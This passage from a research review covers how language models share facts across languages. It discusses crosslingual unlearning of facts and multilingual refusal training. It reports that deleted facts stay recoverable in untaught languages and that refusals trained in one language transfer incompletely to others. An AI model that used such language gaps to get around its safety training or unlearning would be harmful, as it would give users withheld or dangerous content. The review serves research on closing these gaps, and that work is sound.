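Piratla and colleagues asked five models each question ten times in each language. ECLeKTic answers are free text, so they converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averaged the lists. They compared the source-language average with the average over all eleven target languages. The two moved closer together as more answers were averaged, and for about 90 percent of ECLeKTic questions they ended up as close as correct answers in different languages normally are. A similar calculation on mixed-language MMLU gave about 95 percent. The researchers conclude that in 90 to 95 percent of cases, the difference between languages comes from scatter among individual answers.

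This evidence is less decisive than it seems, because the percentages cover all questions, including those a model answers the same way in every language from the start. In this paper, GPT-5's accuracy gap on ECLeKTic is only 6 points, and the largest gap, DeepSeek-R1's, is 13 points. If a model's most likely answer differed in the target language for a tenth of the questions, that alone could produce much of the gap. Averaging over eleven languages may also cancel out errors consistent within one language, such as a wrong answer the model always gives in Korean.

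Accuracy is better evidence, and a program can check it exactly on the about 18 percent of ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year. Target accuracy on these questions rose with the number of answers, and with ten answers the remaining gap was statistically insignificant for three of four models. If the barrier made the facts inaccessible, the gap wouldn't disappear like this. But there are only around 70 such questions, so the test could have missed a modest gap.

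The scatter account also predicts that a model that is very sure in the source language should be fairly sure in the target language. If it gives its favourite answer with probability $c$ in the source language, there are $m$ possible answers, and $\gamma=\alpha_t/\alpha_s$ is at most 1, then its probability of giving that answer in the target language is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(m-1)^{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)^{\gamma}}.$$

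With 11 possible answers and $\gamma=0.5$, 90 percent confidence in the source language guarantees only 49 percent confidence in the target language, while 99.9 percent guarantees 91 percent. Agreement between languages rose with source confidence on both benchmarks. But models are also most confident about facts that appear often in their training data, which are the facts most likely to appear in several languages, so a crosslingual barrier could produce the same trend.

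### Showing the question in several languages

Piratla and colleagues also tried putting several translations of a question into one prompt. They left out the source language and every language in its script, so that the prompt wouldn't give away the original wording. The model then answered once. This table compares the ordinary prompt with one containing five extra translations:

| Model | Target accuracy | With translations | Gap | Gap with translations |
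|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.0 | 54.5 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9 | 63.7 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.3 | 41.5 | 3.8 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 58.6 | 62.5 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.9 | 42.9 | 13.4 | 8.5 |

These baselines are higher than those in the earlier version of the paper, so the results are best compared within each row. Target accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points. The share of questions a model got right in both languages also rose, from 50.9 to 54.8 percent for GPT-5 and from 23.7 to 35.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Translating the question into English first was less reliable: it helped three of the models but slightly hurt both versions of GPT-5.

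The translations add no facts, so the models must already have had many of the answers they failed to give. It is less clear whether the translations work by averaging out uncertainty, because they also show the model the key name in several spellings, any of which might help it recall the fact better than the original question does. That would help even if the model had poor access to the fact in some languages.

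The method did worse in a smaller test where both the source and target were Hebrew or Indonesian. Scores fell for four of the six models, and the share of questions GPT-5 answered correctly in both languages dropped from 46.6 to 31.0 percent. Piratla and colleagues still say their findings hold across high- and low-resource languages.

The paper acknowledges several other limits. The translations came with the dataset, and a real user wouldn't have them. The analysis may not apply to languages that are rare in the training data. Some of the cases that look locked may be translation errors, such as a festival called "Rock Basement" that became "Rock Cellar" in Chinese. The paper also doesn't explain why answers scatter more in the target language.

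In a side experiment, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70 percent of the lost accuracy when the names in a target-language question were put back into the source language. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from failing to recognise who or what the question is about.

### Script, names and reasoning

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) looked more closely at names in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*. They used ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo to test five open models that write out their reasoning before answering, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B.

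A model may do badly in Hindi because it reads Hindi poorly rather than because knowledge fails to transfer from another language. To separate the two, Bandarkar and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts whether a model answers a question correctly. The regression accounts for the model, the source language, the model's score on Belebele (a reading test in which the passage contains the answer), and whether the source and target languages share a script, belong to the same family or are the same.

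Correct answers were 12.1 percentage points more likely on ECLeKTic and 13.3 on MultiLoKo when the question's language shared a script with the source language. Language family had no significant additional effect and, more surprisingly, neither did asking in the source language itself. When reading ability and script are equal, models seem to answer a question about a German fact about as well in Spanish as in German. These are correlations, and obscure names may be harder to translate across scripts, which would make those questions harder for reasons unrelated to the model.

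An experiment by Bandarkar and colleagues avoids that objection by comparing the same questions with and without help. They started the model's reasoning with a sentence giving the key name in its source language, and used the same opening without the name as a control. Averaged over three models, adding the name raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 when they matched. For Qwen3-235B, accuracy across scripts rose from 26.1 to 28.6 percent, while accuracy within a script stayed at 32.7. Names are therefore part of the problem, but more than half of this model's gap between cross-script and same-script accuracy remained. Piratla and colleagues found a larger effect with Gemini 2.0, though they changed the question itself and used different models.

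Models can also learn to look for the original name themselves. Bandarkar and colleagues had Gemini write sample reasoning about what a name might have been before translation. One example is a Hungarian question about when "Dzeelda" came out, with reasoning that this is probably the video game *Zelda*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 599 such examples and Qwen3-30B on 387, without checking whether the answers were right, because they wanted to teach the models to reason this way.

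The gains were modest, but larger across scripts and in low-resource languages. On ECLeKTic, Qwen3-30B improved from 18.1 to 18.9 percent overall and from 15.1 to 16.3 percent in languages with non-Latin scripts. The training was largely unrelated to the facts in the test, so even a small gain suggests that the model had been failing to retrieve some facts it had already stored.

The language a model reasons in may also matter. These models nearly always reason in English, whatever the language of the question. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers wrongly when it reasons in English but correctly when it reasons in Japanese. In such cases the model has the fact but fails to recall it when reasoning in English.

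### Why do small models share so little?

If finished models can retrieve most facts when asked in other languages, it is puzzling that Gaber and colleagues found almost no sharing between languages in models they trained from scratch. Scatter from random sampling can't explain this, because Gaber and colleagues and Oji and colleagues both took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. That answer was still usually wrong when the fact had appeared in training only in the other language.

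Scale and training may account for part of the difference. Gaber and colleagues' models were far smaller than GPT-5 or Gemini, and had neither parallel documents nor later training in reasoning to help them connect names across scripts.

The facts also differ, because nobody controlled which languages the ECLeKTic facts appeared in when GPT-5 and Gemini were trained. A model's training data might have mentioned Kreeda Bharti many times in Hindi and a few times in English. The model could then have learned the date separately in each language, well in Hindi and poorly in English, and its English answers would scatter around 1992 without any transfer. The voting experiment can show that a model can retrieve a fact in the target language, but not whether the fact transferred from another language or was learned directly from text in the target language.

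Gaber and colleagues argue that repairs after pretraining may restore access to knowledge but can't recover the capacity and computing power a model used to learn the same fact twice. For example, better prompts could make GPT-5 give the same answer in Hindi and English while leaving two separate copies of the fact in its weights.

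## Deleting knowledge and training refusals across languages

Deleting facts from a model is another way to test how languages share knowledge. If the model stores a fact separately in each language, deleting it in English should leave it available in Turkish. If the languages share one copy, a single deletion could remove it in every language.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen chosen data. The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the data whose effects the model should keep. Some of the demand comes from privacy law, since models can memorise personal details and the European Union's data protection rules include a "right to be forgotten". Developers may also want to remove dangerous instructions or stereotypes. The surest method is to retrain the model without the forget set, but that costs too much to repeat for every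 request. Most methods instead train the finished model a little further.

The TOFU benchmark uses invented authors to test unlearning. Chua and colleagues used them only to teach facts and did not test unlearning, so the evidence on deletion comes from later work.

### Deleting a fact in another language

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) separately varied the languages in which a model was taught facts, made to delete them and asked about them. The researchers translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 200 authors in one language. To delete the facts about two authors, they trained the model to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the correct answers, while preserving what it had learned about the other 198. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely its meaning matched the correct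 answer.

Before any deletion, the model scored 93 on English questions about facts it was taught in English, but only 10 to 15 on questions in the other four languages. When the researchers told it to answer in English, its score rose by 61 points on German questions and by 27 to 30 points on Chinese, Russian and Turkish questions. The model could evidently recall many of the facts when asked in German but couldn't state them in German. This doesn't explain the whole gap for every language, since scores on facts taught in Chinese rose by only 10 to 12 points when the model answered in Chinese.

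The table shows the results when Xiang and colleagues deleted facts either in English or in the language they had used to teach those facts. All scores are for questions in the language used for teaching.

| Facts taught in | Score before deletion | Change after deletion in English | Change after deletion in the taught language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −90 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 |
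| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −95 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −90 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 |

For facts taught in Turkish, deletion in English lowered the Turkish score from 99 to 44, even though the model had scored only 11 when asked about those facts in English. This makes sense if English questions reach the same stored facts as Turkish ones and the model merely struggles to answer in English. Across all language pairs, deletion also tended to transfer better where answering in the taught language helped more, with a correlation of 0.50.

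By contrast, deletion in English didn't make facts taught in Chinese harder to recall in Chinese. Script may be part of the reason, as it was for recall. English and Turkish questions spell the authors' names in much the same letters, so the training may have taught the model to answer "I don't know" to questions containing a particular name. Xiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Script can't be the only factor, because deletion in Turkish lowered the score for facts taught in English by only 16 points, with wide uncertainty.

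The researchers compared the model's internal representations of each question before and after deletion. The early and middle layers barely changed, and most of the difference appeared in the later layers, which prepare the answer. This suggests that deletion mainly suppresses answers rather than removing knowledge, as does the finding that much of the deleted knowledge was recoverable. However, the similarity measure is high even for unrelated questions, so it could miss small changes, and a second analysis found that representations of Chinese questions had clearly separated by layer 10.

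Results were similar for a second model, Gemma2-9B, and for two other deletion methods. But all these facts came from fine-tuning, and deletion may work differently on facts learned during pretraining.

### How much remains in 174 languages and scripts

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, extended this kind of test to 174 language–script pairs, counting a language written in two scripts twice. They taught three small models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, invented facts in each of 27 languages separately, which produced 81 models. For each of these, they also trained a reference model on the retain set alone to show how the model would behave if it had never seen the forget set.

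Let $p$ be the average probability that a model gives to the correct answers, adjusted for their length. The residual access after deletion is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}-p_{\text{reference}}}{p_{\text{taught}}-p_{\text{reference}}}.$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.60 after teaching, 0.25 after deletion and 0.10 in the reference model. Then $R=(0.25-0.10)/(0.60-0.10)=0.30$, so 30 percent of the access gained from the forget set remains. A score of 0 means that $p$ has fallen to the reference model's level. A negative score means that deletion went too far and made the correct answer less likely than in a model that had never seen it.

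Teaching raised $p$ by an average of 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the taught language. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language and 0.09 when both were. As in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, having to answer in a new language caused much of the drop. But these gains are relative to the original model rather than the reference model, so some of the 0.47 may come from learning how TOFU answers are usually worded. The 0.09 is also an average over many languages that these small models handle poorly.

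How far deletion spreads depends on the method. Skow and colleagues compared SimNPO, which trains the model to make the forget-set answers less likely; GradDiff, which increases the model's error on the forget set while reducing it on the retain set; and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set. They deleted the facts in the language they had taught them in, with these results:

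| Method | Removed in the taught language (%) | Removed with only the question in another language (%) | Removed with question and answer in another language (%) | Left in the worst language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 49.2 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 75.4 |

RMU appears to delete the knowledge completely in the taught language but leaves three quarters of the access to it in the worst other language. GradDiff's 110.5 percent means it pushed correct answers below the reference level on average, but it still left about a quarter of the access in the worst language. The average can therefore hide languages in which deletion largely failed.

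Skow and colleagues deleted facts from nine models that had learned them in six languages. The models still fully disclosed 55.3 percent of the facts after deletion in English alone, but only 13.7 percent after deletion in all six languages. Deleting in all six also did more harm, mostly by raising the share of garbled answers to questions about the deleted facts from 3.1 to 16.9 percent. Damage to retained facts was almost the same either way (0.129 and 0.130 on the probability scale). Deletion in the best combination of three languages did less damage to retained facts (0.105) but left 19.6 percent of the deleted facts fully disclosed.

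Skow and colleagues also built a method for choosing the three languages. It uses harmless text to estimate how similarly a model represents different languages, then picks languages that are close to the ones left out. On new TOFU requests, this cut residual access in the other three languages by 7.8 to 27.3 percent compared with the average choice. But 27 to 45 percent of the access remained, and the improvement was smaller on real news articles. In one test on Llama, reusing the best languages from an earlier request worked much better.

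### Facts learned in several languages

A real person's details may appear online in many languages, and deleting a fact in one language seems to affect the others less when a model has learned the fact in each of them. When Xiang and colleagues taught a model the same facts in English, Chinese and Russian, deleting them in English lowered the English score by 93 points, the Chinese score by 9 and the Russian score by 4.

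In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) taught Aya-Expanse-8B the TOFU dataset in ten languages, then deleted two of the dataset's invented authors in one language at a time. The effect was mostly limited to that language. For example, one author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. After deletion in English, the model named a different award in English but still gave the right one in French.

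Deleting knowledge in one language mostly has a limited effect in others, but there are large exceptions. With one method, deletion in English cut the probability of the correct answers in Russian to 38 percent of its earlier value, and deletion in Russian cut the probability in English to 20 percent. Similarity in syntax predicted the spread better than similarity in sounds, but its correlations were only 0.35 to 0.40, so it accounts for at most about 16 percent of the variation.

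Averages for each language can also mislead when a model has learned facts in several languages. Suppose a model forgets five of ten facts in German and the other five in Russian. It scores 50 percent forgotten in both languages, but someone who asks in both can still get all ten. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, therefore follow each fact across languages. Their persistence score takes the facts that a model fails to give in one language and measures what share it still gives in another.

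Researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B facts about 200 invented people in eight languages, then tried to delete some of those facts in all eight. One method, NPO, lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten. Even when applied in every taught language, it often removed a fact from one language and left it in another. The average persistence score was 0.15 after deleting 1 percent of the facts, 0.37 after 3 percent and 0.31 after 5 percent. Facts that the model had forgotten in English were less likely to survive in other languages, with scores of 0.07, 0.17 and 0.17.

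Hwang and colleagues also tested whether deletion affects the intended facts more than others. They scored each fact by how poorly the model recalled it across languages, then measured how well these scores separated deleted facts from retained ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the eight taught languages, this measure fell from 0.99 to 0.65 as the share of deleted facts rose from 1 to 5 percent. In Afrikaans and Spanish, which they used for neither teaching nor deletion, it fell from 0.70 to 0.51. At 5 percent, deletion no longer affected the chosen facts more than the others in those two languages.

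Other evidence suggests that the barrier to learning is far from complete. In *Learn and Unlearn* (2025), Lu and Koehn planted false information in one language and found that it spread to others. According to Farashah and colleagues, Lu and Koehn also found that standard unlearning in English did not stop the spread. These results are evidence against both a complete separation between languages and a single shared copy of the knowledge that is easy to delete from English. They don't necessarily contradict the low scores in other experiments, because a falsehood can do harm even if a model repeats it only some of the time.

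### Deleting what the languages share

Deletion might spread better across languages if it targeted what they share. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this with their own method, subspace projection. It finds the directions in a model's weights that matter most for the forget set, separates them from those needed for other tasks, and removes them.

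Of seven methods tested on translated versions of TOFU, only subspace projection passed a statistical test for forgetting in languages other than the one used for deletion. A score above 0.1 counts as forgetting. With Llama 3 and deletion in English, the method scored 0.197 in Spanish and 0.249 in Italian. It scored 0.174 in Hindi written in Latin letters but only 0.040 in Hindi's own script, so it did not fully overcome the difference in script. It also lowered the model's general ability score in Hindi by about 31 percent.

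Lizzo and Heck then split the directions into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder specific to each. Removing the shared part made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing one language's remainder mostly affected that language. This is more direct evidence of shared storage than similar representations are, because the researchers changed the weights and observed the effect. It doesn't show that all models store facts this way. Gaber and colleagues found almost no sharing between languages with separate tokens in models they trained from scratch, whereas Lizzo and Heck started from multilingual models that were already trained.

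### Training refusals instead of deleting facts

Changes to a model's behaviour seem to spread across languages more easily than the deletion of particular facts. Farashah and colleagues also trained their model, in English only, to answer "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions that invited a stereotype about a nationality. It then chose fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages. This may be weak evidence that the model had lost the stereotypes, because it might have learned to choose "Unknown" in general. The researchers had to add a safeguard to stop it from doing so on unrelated questions.

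Refusing harmful requests is similar behaviour. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that complied with most such requests and trained them to prefer the refusals. The test set has 1,400 requests per language, and AI models judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the percentage of answers judged harmful. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

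| Model and training | Six high-resource languages | Six lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, before refusal training | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| 70B, English only | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| 70B, all 12 languages | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 8B, before refusal training | 59.77 | 58.99 |
| 8B, English only | 1.76 | 3.29 |
| 8B, all 12 languages | 1.06 | 5.98 |

For the 70B model, training in English alone removed about 87 percent of the harmful answers in the lower-resource languages, much better transfer than in most of the experiments with facts. This was still not enough, but training in all 12 languages almost closed the gap. General knowledge barely changed, with an average score on a multilingual version of MMLU of 72.97 before refusal training and 72.73 after training in all 12 languages.

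Training in all the languages also used 12 times as many examples as training in English alone, so the extra data may explain some of the improvement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because training in the six high-resource languages used six times as many examples as English, and 5.18 percent of answers in the lower-resource languages were still harmful.

For the 8B model, however, English-only training worked better than balanced training in the lower-resource languages. It also made the model much less likely to answer German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian requests in the same language, so the model may have been safer partly because it switched to English. Training only in a lower-resource language transferred poorly to English. After training only in Latvian, the 8B model gave harmful answers to 35 percent of English requests.

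All 12 languages in RefusEU use the Latin script, so it can't show whether refusals transfer as well to Hindi or Amharic. It also measures only the models' answers, not whether the models represent refusal the same way internally across languages.

A model's refusals and its knowledge can vary across languages for different reasons. A model has to recall a specific name to say who dubs Brad Pitt, but it can refuse a harmful request without recalling any fact about the subject. It has to recognise that the request is harmful and then decline. It might fail to do this in a given language because it misunderstands the request, because it recognises harm less reliably in that language, or because its training tied refusal too closely to English wording.

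The breadth of the change may also matter. Xiang and colleagues used the same basic training method as Krasnodębska and colleagues, rewarding a refusal over the original answer. Xiang's model had to stop answering questions about two authors while still answering questions about 198 others, whereas Krasnodębska's could learn to refuse harmful requests in general. A broad rule may transfer more easily than a distinction between particular names, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this.

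Krasnodębska and colleagues' results also show that the gaps in refusals and knowledge can change separately. Training the 70B model in all 12 languages instead of only English reduced its harmful answers in Lithuanian from 8.21 to 0.29 percent, nearly closing the refusal gap. Its knowledge score in Lithuanian stayed about 20 points below its English score under both kinds of training, although a translated knowledge test doesn't isolate the transfer of facts.
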